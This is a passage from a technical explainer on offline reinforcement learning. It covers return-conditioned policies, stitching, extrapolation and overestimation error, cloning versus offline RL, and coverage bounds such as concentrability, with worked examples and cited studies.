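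Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a policy learns from unlimited data. If μ is the logging policy, then

π(a | s, g) = μ(a|s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The policy reweights the logged action proportions by how often each action preceded the requested return. In the log of 100 trips, every trip from A that earned 3 quit, so the policy will quit at A when the requested return is 3. If the requested return is 10, the formula is undefined, because no trip from A earned 10 and P(g | s) is therefore zero.

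A neural network will still produce an action, and sometimes a good one. Chen and colleagues found that on the Atari game Seaquest, asking for a higher return than the best in the log did produce one. But *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the achieved return follows the target up to about the best return in the log, then drops sharply when the target goes higher.

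The policy can earn 10 from A if the user first asks it for 1, then changes the target to 10 at M. Every logged trip from A that earned 1 entered, so the policy enters, and at M the new target makes it go fast. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a very similar example with three states. The policy has learned both halves of the route, but nobody would know to request the lowest return first. Changing the target does not work for a policy that remembers the whole trip, as the Decision Transformer does, because no logged trip entered from A and then earned 10 at M.

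The researchers tested whether neural networks would still stitch logged paths together in a simulated arena, where some paths left the starting area and others reached the goal from elsewhere. When most paths from the start led towards the point where the two kinds met, a return-conditioned network without memory did almost as well as methods with backups, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The researchers then added paths that led from the start in another direction, and the network without memory failed too. Earlier, it had succeeded by following the most common behaviour until it reached a state from which the log contained a path to the goal. One of the methods with backups also struggled in the harder version, so backups make stitching possible but don't guarantee it.

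Long tasks cause trouble even when the learner doesn't need to join parts of different episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case with no randomness in the outcomes where the number of episodes needed grows as 10^(H/2) for H decisions, or ten billion for 20 decisions. The learner needs so many because a single episode has to contain enough good choices. With backups, each choice only has to appear somewhere in the log.

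### Returns that came from luck

Suppose a learner can choose "steady", which always pays 5, or "gamble", which pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. Gambling pays −8 on average. If the log contains 100 examples of each, about ten gambles won, and those are the only episodes with a return of 10. A policy asked for a return of 10 will therefore always gamble. More data does not help, because every new episode that returns 10 will also be a gamble.

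Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, attribute the error to selection. Conditioning on a high return leaves out the occasions when the same action lost, so the policy learns from data in which gambles always win. In their gambling task, the safe action gave a reward of 1, but a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. They add that this weakness doesn't show up in the usual benchmarks, simulated robots and Atari games, because their outcomes are nearly deterministic.

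A more modest target would solve the first example, since a policy given a target of 5 chooses "steady". But sometimes no target works. In a case adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the only possible targets are success and failure. Action X succeeds 90% of the time but makes up 10% of the log, while action Y succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Out of 100 episodes, nine successes come from X and nine from Y. A policy given success as its target therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, although always choosing X would succeed in 90%.

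Their general result puts limits on both problems. Let α be the share of logged episodes from the starting state that achieve exactly the requested return, and let ε be the largest chance that a step departs from its usual outcome. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the target falls by each reward received, then

shortfall from the target ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

When outcomes are certain, ε is zero and the policy achieves the target return, provided that the log contains some examples of it. Even a little randomness can make the bound too loose to be useful. With 20 steps, a 1% chance of an unexpected outcome at each step, and one episode in ten achieving the target, the bound is 48, which is more than the highest possible return of 20.

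Paster and colleagues propose replacing each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. Their program groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group does not help to predict what the environment will do next, which means the groups can reflect what the learner did but not whether it was lucky. In the first example, the gamblers would form one group with an average of −8 and the rest another with an average of 5, so the highest available target would select "steady". On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this method scored 0.99 at Connect Four against a randomised opponent, compared with 0.80 for the Decision Transformer and 0.61 for CQL. The method needs an extra round of training to learn the groups, in which one network is trained to predict the next state and another is trained to make the groups useless for that prediction.

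### Repairs that bring back the backup

More recent work has mostly focused on stitching. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, describe three earlier fixes: replacing the logged returns with learned action values, shortening the network's memory when the past is unhelpful, and predicting the best return that the log supports. They develop the third idea and drop the rule that the target must fall by each reward received. Instead, their policy conditions on the highest return-to-go that any logged episode achieved from the current state.

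From A this target is 3, so the policy still quits. To improve on this, Liu and colleagues relabel the log. They replace an action's return-to-go with its reward plus the best return-to-go recorded from the next state, if that is higher. After one pass, the fifty trips that entered at A have a return-to-go of 10 there. The target at A is now 10, so the policy enters and goes fast. Liu and colleagues prove that H − 1 passes are enough to find the best route that the log supports, if outcomes are certain.

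The relabelling rule closely resembles the backup it was meant to avoid. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two because each relabelling pass uses only returns available from the previous pass, whereas dynamic programming needs the optimal value of the next state. But fitted Q iteration also works from the previous round's estimates, so the difference is small in practice. When outcomes are random, the highest recorded return may be due to luck, which they acknowledge is still an open problem.

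Their experiments, which used the version without relabelling, suggest that asking for the best recorded return is not enough. The tests used simulated mazes, where a four-legged robot usually has to combine parts of several logged routes. In two medium-sized mazes, the ordinary Decision Transformer scored 0 out of 100 and the repaired one scored between 1.4 and 3.4. In one of these mazes, adding learned action values raised the repaired version's score to about 50, and an existing transformer that also used action values scored 59.

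Estimating the best return also requires care. In a simpler maze, the program predicted a high percentile of the logged returns. When 10% of the episodes showed the way to the goal, the 95th percentile worked but the 85th did not. When only 1% did, the 99th was needed. The user therefore has to know roughly how rare good behaviour is in order to choose the percentile.

*DT-JEPA* (2026) describes successors to the Decision Transformer that condition on example episodes or future states as well as returns, and *Decision Titan* (2026) adds a long-term memory. A longer memory can help when the present state leaves out something important, but it doesn't join parts of different episodes. In the log of 100 trips, remembering the start makes this stitching harder. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls stitching "the central limitation" of the approach.

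### Offline RL against cloning

Stitching explains why offline RL should outperform behavioural cloning when the log consists of useful fragments. The better choice is less obvious when a competent demonstrator produced the log. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) made an influential early attempt to settle this in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, using CQL as the offline RL method. The table gives success rates on three tasks for a simulated robot arm. A hand-written program produced the expert logs, and a less reliable version of it produced noisy logs of the same size.

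| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned offline RL, expert data | Tuned offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The first and last columns differ in both method and data. On the same expert data, tuned offline RL was 9 to 32 percentage points ahead of cloning. Moving from expert to noisy data added another 41 to 62 points, so much of the advantage came from what the noisy log contained. It includes both recoveries and failures, which the rewards distinguish, while an expert that rarely strays provides few examples of how to recover. Kumar and colleagues recommend collecting such data on purpose where this is easy, for instance by running a clone and recording its attempts. This requires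 new interaction, so the advice applies only to people who can still influence what is logged.

They also compared repeated improvement with a single step on seven Atari games. The one-step method did significantly worse than CQL on noisy data, even though the researchers had tuned it by letting it play the games.

Offline RL needed careful tuning. Across the 11 expert datasets in the main comparison, which also included mazes and a simulated hand, untuned CQL beat cloning on only one. Tuned CQL beat it on eight, although some of those leads were smaller than the variation between runs. In a medium-sized maze, for example, cloning succeeded 53.2% of the time, untuned CQL 20.8% and tuned CQL 55.9%. The researchers tuned CQL using only the log, checking whether the learned values looked implausible and adjusting the network accordingly. Cloning had an advantage too, because they reported its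 best version from any point in training.

### Critical states

Kumar and colleagues explain the advantage on expert data partly by the presence of critical states, where only a few actions work. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways, but it has to close its gripper precisely.

They call a state non-critical if a large set of actions all have values within ε/H of the best, while the remaining actions are clearly worse. A policy that picks any of these good actions at each of H steps loses at most about ε in total. Rewards allow a learner to identify the whole set, so it can choose well without matching the expert. A clone treats the expert's choice as the only correct one and has to learn it from however many examples the log contains. The two methods are more evenly matched at critical states, where imitating the expert is the right thing to do.

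By this argument, offline RL should gain most when critical states are rare, and little when every step matters, as on a path along a cliff. The argument also depends on the learner being able to tell from the rewards which actions are good enough. Kumar and colleagues express the same argument as formal error bounds.

Their experiments on small grids show that starting positions also matter. When the data came from an optimal expert and the starting positions were the same in training and use, cloning did best. When the starting positions changed, offline RL did much better than cloning, even though the expert had acted perfectly in every logged state. The log no longer matched the mixture of states the learner met in use, and rewards helped it decide what to do in the less familiar ones.

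### Evidence in favour of cloning

Kumar and colleagues, however, cite several studies in which cloning, or cloning of the best episodes, did better than offline RL, including one on human demonstrations of robot manipulation. On the simulated hand tasks, one earlier group found that offline RL did better on expert data and another found that cloning did better, possibly because they tuned their methods differently. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study that favours cloning when developers can try only a few candidate policies before choosing one. This matters because a method with many settings is less useful to someone who cannot test them.

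Small sets of good demonstrations also favour supervised methods. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared six methods on a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen. With 25 human demonstrations, the Decision Transformer did best and one of the two methods with backups was highly unstable. With 5,000 expert episodes, the methods with backups improved. The demonstrations were good but imperfect, and rewards came at every step, so a learner could improve on them without stitching.

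In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined a small set of expert episodes with a larger set of mixed quality. They gave every action a written description of the task's progress, whether the action was good, and how to correct it. On eight control tasks, clones trained with these descriptions consistently beat CQL, the Decision Transformer and another offline RL method. The comparison is uneven, however, because a program with hand-written rules for each task produced the descriptions from details such as the distance to an object, which gave the clones information that the rewards did not contain. Yang and colleagues showed that richer supervision can make up for the weaknesses of imitation, but most logs of past behaviour don't include such descriptions.

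## Why do untried actions look better than they are?

The learner that found the route worth 10 took its maximum at M over only "slow" and "fast", the two actions in the log. A program that keeps its estimates in a table can do this easily because it can look up which entries have data. Most modern methods use a neural network instead, because there are too many states to list. A network computes a value for any state and action it receives, including "untried" at M, and the output doesn't show whether the log contains a thousand examples of the action or none.

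Suppose the network returns 14 for "untried". The next backup uses this number:

Q(A, enter) = 0 + max(1, 10, 14) = 14

The learner now enters at A and takes "untried" at M. In the world where that action has a reward of −20, every trip from either starting point yields −20, compared with an average of 2.7 in the log. Yet the estimates fit all 160 logged four-tuples perfectly. The logged rewards were 1 for "slow", 10 for "fast" and 3 for "quit", and "enter" led to a state whose best action has an estimated value of 14.

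The error can also cause wrong choices in situations that the log covers well. Entering is the right choice here because going fast makes it worth 10. But if quitting were worth 12 instead of 3, a learner that considered only logged actions would quit and get 12. The learner with the network would still enter, because its estimate of 14 is higher than 12, and would get −20. It would make this mistake at A, where the log has 90 examples, entirely because of an action at M that the log doesn't contain.

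### Extrapolation error

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) introduced the term extrapolation error for this problem, in which the estimated value of an action is wrong because the action is rare in the log or missing from it. If an action is missing, its estimate depends on whatever similar entries the network has seen, and may be arbitrarily wrong. If it is rare, chance can mislead the learner. For example, an action that succeeds one time in ten looks certain to succeed if the only traveller who tried it was lucky. The training objective makes the problem worse because it averages the error over logged entries. Large errors on rare actions may barely raise that average, even if the new policy will take those actions all the time.

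A table isn't safe either unless the learner restricts the maximum to logged actions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a table never updates the initial value of a missing action, as if the action ended the episode with a reward equal to that value. With initial values of 0, a learner at M would ignore "untried" and go fast. But if every logged reward were negative, as when each minute of travel loses a point, the 0 for "untried" would be the highest number in the table.

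An example in their appendix shows that a learner can choose badly even when the log contains only the best policy's actions. There are two states, and the best policy alternates between them, taking action X in the first for a reward of 1 and action Y in the second for no reward. The log contains one example of each. The learner uses an older method that estimates an action's value from the logged states where it was taken, giving more weight to similar states. With only one example per action, it gives each action the same value in every state. If γ is 0.9, it values X at 5.26 and Y at 4.74, which is correct for both logged decisions. But it also values X at 5.26 in the second state, where X gives no reward, so it chooses X in both states.

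### The maximum selects the largest errors

Some of a network's guesses about missing actions are too low. If it had returned −5 for "untried", the learner would have gone fast and earned 10. Overestimates do more harm because the learner takes the maximum, which favours them over underestimates. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) was the first paper to analyse this effect.

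Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the ten averages 1.54. With two actions the largest would average 0.56, and with a hundred, 2.51. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) simulated this case and confirmed that this overestimate grows with the number of actions.

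Backups then accumulate the bias. Let every state have ten such actions, let all rewards be 0, and let b be the average overestimate after k backups. The next backup starts from estimates that are already too high by b, adds 1.54 by taking the maximum, and discounts the result:

new b = γ(b + 1.54)

The true value of every action is 0, but with γ at 0.99 the bias is about 15 after ten backups and 97 after a hundred, and it approaches 0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01 ≈ 152. With γ at 0.9, the limit is only about 14.

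This calculation describes a bad case because it assumes that all actions are equally good and that every backup introduces fresh errors of the same size. Thrun and Schwartz show that the bias disappears when the best action's value exceeds the others by more than the errors can offset. But they also saw severe overestimation in practice. They trained a simulated robot with five possible movements to reach a goal, and even with their best method, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98. In one of the less successful networks, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

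If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the learner would still choose the right actions, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out. But estimates learned from a log have very uneven errors. Suppose the log covers five of the ten actions so thoroughly that their estimates are exact, but omits the other five, whose estimates still have errors with a standard deviation of 1. A missing action will have the highest estimate unless all five errors are negative, which happens only once in 32 times. More data on the five familiar actions would not change this.

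Errors don't have to be random to cause overestimates. Van Hasselt and colleagues also fitted curves to the exact values of ten actions at selected states, leaving a gap in a different place for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through all the known points but were further from the true values in the gaps, so the overestimates there were larger.

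Their remedy, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the average bias in the example falls from 1.54 to 0. The usual version for neural networks, Double DQN, evaluates actions with an older copy of the same network, so the errors are related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it as only a partial solution. Even with two independent networks, the learner would still choose whichever action the first one overrates.

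### What happens when the learner can try the action

An online learner with the same estimate of 14 would take "untried" on its next visit to M and receive −20. After it learns from this result, the maximum at M returns to 10, and the next backup lowers the value of "enter" to 10 as well. Correcting the mistake takes one bad trip, or a few if the network adjusts slowly.

Overestimates tend to correct themselves online, because the learner tries the overrated action and observes the result. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful, since they encourage exploration. Underestimates last longer, because the learner avoids the action and so collects no data to correct them. Online methods usually deal with this by taking some actions at random.

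An offline learner cannot add the missing entry (M, untried, −20, end) to the log. However long it trains, each round uses the same 160 four-tuples and whatever the network returns for "untried".

Even new data may not fully correct these overestimates. The Atari programs that van Hasselt and colleagues studied collected their own experience, yet some still vastly overestimated the value of their policies. Their scores fell when the overestimation began. Trying an action corrects the error in its estimated value, but new errors keep arising in other estimates as the network changes.

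### Three logs from a hopping robot

In principle, Q-learning can use data from any policy. Fujimoto and colleagues tested how well this works with a fixed log, using a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which handles continuous actions such as the force on each joint. One network estimates the value of an action, and another learns to produce actions with high estimates. The second network replaces Q-learning's maximum over actions, and because it can produce any force in the possible range, it can arrive at one whose value the first network overestimates.

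The researchers trained offline learners on three kinds of log, each from another DDPG program.

| Log | How the other program produced it | Result for the offline learner |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Stored everything from 1 million steps of its own training, with large random changes to its actions | Much worse than the other program, with unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | Trained for 1 million steps with smaller random changes, while the offline learner trained on the same data | Worse in every trial, although the other program's estimates stayed stable |
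| Imitation | Acted as a trained expert for 1 million steps | Soon departed from the expert's actions and failed to learn, with rapidly diverging estimates |

The concurrent log gives the clearest comparison. Both programs used the same method and learned from the same data, so the data were evidently good enough to learn from. The programs had different initial networks, and only one of them chose the actions, so only that one could learn what its own mistakes led to.

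The expert log would be the easiest for a supervised learner, and cloning did best on it. But it gives a learner that relies on value estimates little evidence that bad actions are bad, because an expert rarely takes them. The final buffer was much more varied, but the value estimates were still unstable.

A version of the method that stayed close to the logged actions matched or beat the program that collected the data on all three logs, which supports the diagnosis of extrapolation error. These experiments did not show whether the backups caused the failure or only made it worse.

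### Paired learners

Ostrovski and colleagues extended the concurrent design in their experiments with active and passive Atari programs, which started from different random weights. The idea came from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two kittens saw the same things but only the one that controlled where they moved developed adequate visual skills.

The researchers ran their pairs of programs on 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two programs rated different actions highest in more than 75% of the states in the data, averaged across the games. They usually gave similar values to the actions that the active program rated highest, but their values for other actions differed more. In about 12 of the games, the passive program strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training continued.

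So in most games, the passive program did badly without such extreme estimates. A small error is enough to make it choose the wrong action. If the best action is worth 10 and the active program seldom takes another worth 5, the passive program will choose the worse action once it overrates that action by more than 5. In games where one bad move does serious damage, a few such errors can ruin the score. Both programs used Double DQN, which separates choosing an action from evaluating it, but this did not prevent the errors.

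Different starting weights do not explain the failure either. In another experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary program for a while, then copied it exactly. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. The copy started with the same good policy that produced its data, so it only had to maintain its performance. In all but the easiest games, its score fell rapidly.

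The decline was slower when the copy trained on the last million steps stored before the split. Those steps came from successive versions of the program, which sometimes chose different actions, so they covered more alternatives than data from a single frozen policy did. Larger stores of experience also delayed the decline in the original paired setting. Training the passive program more often on each batch made its performance worse, which suggests that it wasn't simply learning too slowly.

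The researchers next removed the backups and trained the copy to predict the return that followed each logged action, which is ordinary supervised regression. Its predictions for the logged actions became accurate, but its play still collapsed when it chose the actions with the highest predicted returns. A fresh network trained in the same way never did better than random play. The result was similar with SARSA, whose backups use the action the policy actually took next instead of the action with the highest estimated value.

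At junction M, a learner can predict the returns of the logged actions accurately and still play badly. Regression on the logged returns correctly gives 1 for "slow" and 10 for "fast", but the network also outputs a value for "untried". If that value is 14, the learner chooses "untried". This happens without any backup, and the learner takes a maximum only once, when it chooses its action.

Information about neglected actions helped much more than extra training. When the passive program learned to reproduce the active program's values for every action, including those it had not taken, the gap shrank greatly and closed in some games. This training is much closer to supervised learning with full labels. More random actions by the active program also helped. Randomness in the game itself made little difference, because it added no new choices to the data.

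The most direct remedy was to let the passive program generate some of its own training data. The gap narrowed substantially when 10% to 20% of the data came from the program's own play, and disappeared at 50%. Even the small share helps because it shows what happens when the program takes the actions it currently overrates.

### Are backups the cause or an amplifier?

Backups are central to the traditional explanation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* traces this explanation to a six-state problem that Leemon Baird constructed in 1995, in which Q-learning's estimates grow without limit. The problem combines backups, data from a different policy, and a function that shares parameters between states. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named this combination the "deadly triad". According to the survey, any two of the three are safe together.

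*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains how the same thing happens in a neural network. Suppose training raises the value of a logged action by 1 to bring it closer to its target. The target includes the value of an action in the next state. The network may treat the two actions as similar, so that the update raises the second value too. If the second value rises by 1.2 and γ is 0.99, the target rises by about 1.19. The gap between the first value and its target is now larger than before, so the next update raises both values again.

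Yue and colleagues derived a measure of this feedback from the network's parameters and used it to predict whether training would diverge. In one run, they fitted the predicted growth curve to updates 450 to 500 and calculated that the estimates would become infinite at update 605, which is where training broke down. The preferred actions also moved to the edge of the permitted range, such as the maximum force on a joint, where the network was extrapolating furthest. Their theory leaves out a common safeguard, computing targets with a slowly changing copy of the network, so practical systems may behave less regularly.

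This is good evidence that backups can turn a modest error into an unlimited one. It is consistent with the paired experiments, because the two groups studied different failures. Estimates can grow without limit only if they feed into their own targets, but a policy can choose badly just because one missing action looks slightly better than the best logged one.

In the earlier test, sharing targets removed the passive programs' overestimation but barely improved their scores. Backups therefore amplify the problem but are not its original source. The amplification can still be very harmful, and it probably caused much of the damage in the Hopper experiments, where the estimates diverged.

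Yue and colleagues propose a fix that also suggests the network's guesses are the source of the problem. They rescale the signals inside each layer (layer normalisation), which limits how strongly an update affects distant actions. The learner still uses backups, but its estimates remain stable. When they kept only 1% of the steps in nine simulated robot logs, layer normalisation raised the total score of conservative Q-learning from about 50 to 300, on a scale where an expert would score about 900. With the full logs, it made little difference.

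### Learned models have the same weakness

Later work has mostly confirmed the basic mechanism. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how taking the maximum can select an action that is not in the log, and how the backup then spreads the error in that action's estimated value. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces overestimation to unfamiliar actions in the next state.

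In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program can avoid the problem by learning how the world works instead of learning action values directly. The test covered 31 tasks and used DreamerV3, a program that learns to predict the results of its actions and trains its policy on imagined episodes. They repeated the paired design and added a passive program with access to the active program's complete log from the start.

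The offline programs performed worse across many tasks because their policies learned to exploit mistakes in the predictions. For example, a model trained on logged journeys through a maze may wrongly predict a short cut through an area nobody visited. The policy then heads for that area, where the model's next predictions are even less reliable. An active program would soon discover the mistake and correct its model.

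In another test, the passive programs used the same model as their active partners throughout training. The gap almost disappeared in one hopping task but remained large in one with a four-legged robot. As in the Atari experiments with identical targets, removing one source of error did not always produce a good policy.

Chen and colleagues also found that the later, more expert half of an active program's experience was a worse training set than the whole. Data from a program that explored on purpose helped, and in most cases the passive programs then did about as well as their active partners. But on difficult tasks, pure exploration produced too little useful experience of the task. Letting the passive programs collect 10% of their data themselves, close to the figure for Atari, largely restored their performance. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, though, a passive program with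 the complete log could match the active one without new data.

### Language models can fail for a different reason

Language models now provide a large-scale version of the same experiment. Developers often train them by sampling answers to problems, checking which are correct, and making the correct ones more likely. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes four methods that trained models only on a fixed pool of recorded answers. The best method raised a small model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 33% to 60% in 240 updates. Accuracy then fell with that method and two of the others as the models moved further from the policy that had produced the pool.

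In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) stored every answer from an online training run, then applied the same updates in the same order to a fresh copy of the starting model. Without numerical differences or other random variation, the copy would have followed the original exactly. Instead, its accuracy on a mathematics test improved at first, then fell almost to zero within 100 steps. This resembles the collapse of the passive Atari programs, but extrapolated action values need not be responsible.

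The replayed training method does not estimate the value of answers that nobody sampled. It gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, then subtracts the average success rate, so training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. For the model that produced the answers, the effect of the subtraction averages out to zero. Once the copy differs slightly from that model, the effect is no longer zero and can push the two further apart. Reweighting the answers to allow for the difference delayed the collapse until about step 600 but did not prevent it.

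Sheng and colleagues then cloned all the recorded answers in order, right and wrong, without using the rewards. On each of four tests, the copy's average performance was within about 1 percentage point of the original's. The recorded answers therefore contained enough information to reproduce the improvement, and the collapse came from the replayed learning rule. A collapse on recorded data does not by itself prove extrapolation error.

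Cloning worked so well here because the model that produced the answers was improving. With the same batches in reverse order, the copy's accuracy rose from about 57% to 70% during the first 100 updates, while it was learning from the best answers. Accuracy then fell back to about 57% as the copy learned from the poorer answers produced earlier.

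## How much must the log cover?

The passive Atari programs made errors on actions that their partners had seldom taken. Whether an action is too rare in a log depends on how often a good policy would use it. An action that makes up 1% of the log may appear often enough for a policy that takes it once in a thousand decisions, but too rarely for one that takes it all the time.

### Comparing the log with a good policy

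The usual measure of coverage compares these two frequencies. Let d*(s,a) be the share of the best policy's decisions in which it takes action a in state s, and let μ(s,a) be the share of the log's entries with that state and action. The concentrability coefficient C* is the largest ratio between them:

C* = max d*(s,a) / μ(s,a)

If "untried" has a reward of −20 in the log of 100 trips, the best policy is to enter at A and go fast at M. Under this policy, every trip has two decisions, and half of all decisions are to go fast.

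| State and action | Share of the 160 log entries | Share of the best policy's decisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, enter | 31.25% | 45% | 1.44 |
| A, quit | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| B, go to M | 6.25% | 5% | 0.8 |
| M, slow | 31.25% | 0% | 0 |
| M, fast | 6.25% | 50% | 8 |

C* is therefore 8. If "untried" has a reward of 20 instead, the best policy takes it on every trip, the log has no examples of it, and C* is infinite. Both cases produce the same log, so nobody can work out C* from the log alone.

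Steier notes that when the coefficient is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. *A Tutorial: An Intuitive Explanation of Offline Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that with weaker coverage, a learner can still aim to do about as well as a policy that the log covers, instead of trying to find the best policy. Going fast at M is the best choice that this log supports, whatever reward "untried" would give.

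C* is at least 1 because both sets of shares add up to 100%. It equals 1 only if the log has exactly the same mix of states and actions as the best policy. Ordinary supervised learning starts from this favourable case.

When there are few states, coverage directly limits what a learner can find out. If a policy often visits a state that makes up only a share μ of the log, a learner needs 1/μ entries on average to see the reward there even once (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024, *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*).

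A finite C* means that the log covers one good policy, a condition called single-policy concentrability. All-policy concentrability requires a limit on the ratio for every policy. The log of 100 trips fails this requirement because some policies take "untried". Even when a log has no gaps, the ratio can be large for some policies. If a traveller can choose any of 1,000 streets, the street that appears least often makes up at most a thousandth of the log, so a policy that always takes it has a ratio of at least 1,000.

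### What cloning and offline RL can guarantee

Kumar and colleagues used C* to compare cloning with offline RL on tasks where returns lie between 0 and 1. Let S be the number of states, N the number of logged four-tuples, and H the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is 40 if γ is 0.975. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy are

cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

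offline RL: √(C* × SH/N) + C* × SH/N

The offline RL method keeps its values in a table and subtracts a penalty from those with little evidence behind them.

More data does not reduce the first term for cloning, because a clone with unlimited data still copies the logging policy's mistakes. When C* is 1.01, the log can differ from the best policy's behaviour in only about 1% of decisions. But over a horizon of 40, the term is 0.01 × 40 / 2 = 0.2, a fifth of the highest possible return. The table shows the full bounds for a task with 100 states.

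| Logged four-tuples | Bound for cloning | Bound for offline RL |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 100 million | 0.20 | 0.006 |

Cloning has the better guarantee when there is little data, but the bound for offline RL keeps falling as the log grows, roughly as the square root of C* × SH/N. Poorer coverage means a higher C*, and the amount of data needed rises in proportion, so a log with a C* of 8 has to be about eight times as large as one with a C* of 1 for the same guarantee. At a C* of 8, the first term of cloning's bound would be 140, which guarantees nothing because no policy can fall short by more than 1.

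If C* is exactly 1, the log contains only the best policy's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues prove that every offline method can then fall short of that policy by an amount on the order of SH/N. No method can improve on cloning's guarantee by more than logarithmic factors. The remaining errors come from states missing from the log, where offline RL, like cloning, has no data to show which action is best. In practice, C* is often slightly above 1 even with expert data, because experts make mistakes or the starting conditions change between logging and use.

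These formulas compare worst-case guarantees, so they do not prove that cloning will do worse on a particular task. An upper bound may be far above the true shortfall. Showing that a clone must fall short requires an example such as the log of 100 trips, where a clone would earn 2.7 on average however many trips were recorded, while the best policy earns at least 10. The formulas also apply to a method that uses a table, and a method that uses a neural network can fail in ways they do not cover.

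The result for noisy data needs similar caution. Kumar and colleagues derive a bound for offline RL that grows with √H, compared with H for cloning on expert data. Since no return exceeds 1, a bound of √H is too loose to guarantee anything by itself, although its slower growth suggests an advantage on long tasks. Their experiments on small grids provide more direct evidence, because offline RL's lead over cloning grew as they mixed more random behaviour into the expert data.

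### A lock with 20 steps

C* can be enormous even when the logging policy regularly tries every action in every state it reaches. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data a learner needs if somebody has to fix the logging policy in advance, without knowing how the world works. With S states, A actions and H decisions per episode, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy can be on the order of

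A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

The proof uses a combination lock. In each state along a chain, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead to a dead end. Only the correct action in the last state gives a reward, which is random with an average of either +2ε or −2ε. A learner has to determine which, because opening the lock is worthwhile only if the average is positive.

In a lock with 20 steps and two actions per step, a logging policy that chooses at random makes all 20 correct choices with probability 1/2²⁰, or on average once in 1,048,576 episodes. The other episodes don't help a learner decide whether to open the lock. The learner also needs more than one success, because the reward is noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and ε is 0.1, the proof shows that a learner needs more than 21 million episodes to keep its chance of failure below 5%.

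This logging policy easily meets the overlap condition because it gives each action a probability of one half. But the ratio of the best policy's visits to the logging policy's visits doubles at every step, so C* reaches 2²⁰.

A learner that could choose its own actions would need fewer than 100 episodes. Whenever an action led to a dead end, the learner would try the other action next time, so it would know the combination after at most 20 failures. It could then open the lock about 70 more times to find out whether the average reward was positive, with the same 5% chance of error.

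Supervised learning avoids this growth because every example includes the correct answer. One labelled episode would reveal the whole combination. More generally, the number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. If one of 2²⁰ rules is always right, 169 labelled examples are enough to find, with 95% probability, a rule that is wrong on at most 10% of new cases.

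### Why a good starting policy may not help

Xiao and colleagues show that the same limit applies even if the logging policy is within 2ε of the best one. In the lock, the best possible return is 2ε, and a logging policy that almost never reaches the last state earns about 0. That policy is nearly optimal, but its log contains almost no evidence about the combination that earns the remaining 2ε. A learner needs that combination even to halve the shortfall.

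A logging policy with strong preferences can make the problem worse. If it takes one action 90% of the time in every state, and the other action is always correct, it opens a 20-step lock once in 10²⁰ episodes on average. Choosing uniformly at random is therefore the safest plan for someone who knows nothing about the lock.

If the policy's preferred action is always the correct one, however, it opens the lock in 12% of episodes (0.9²⁰). A good starting policy therefore helps when it mostly takes the right actions and occasionally departs from them. It may not help when its return is good only because even the best policy could do little better. Xiao and colleagues point out that nearly all the promising results on offline RL benchmarks come from the helpful kind of log, produced by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider such logs unrealistic, so benchmark scores may be a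 poor guide to results on logs from mediocre behaviour.

### Full coverage can still be too little

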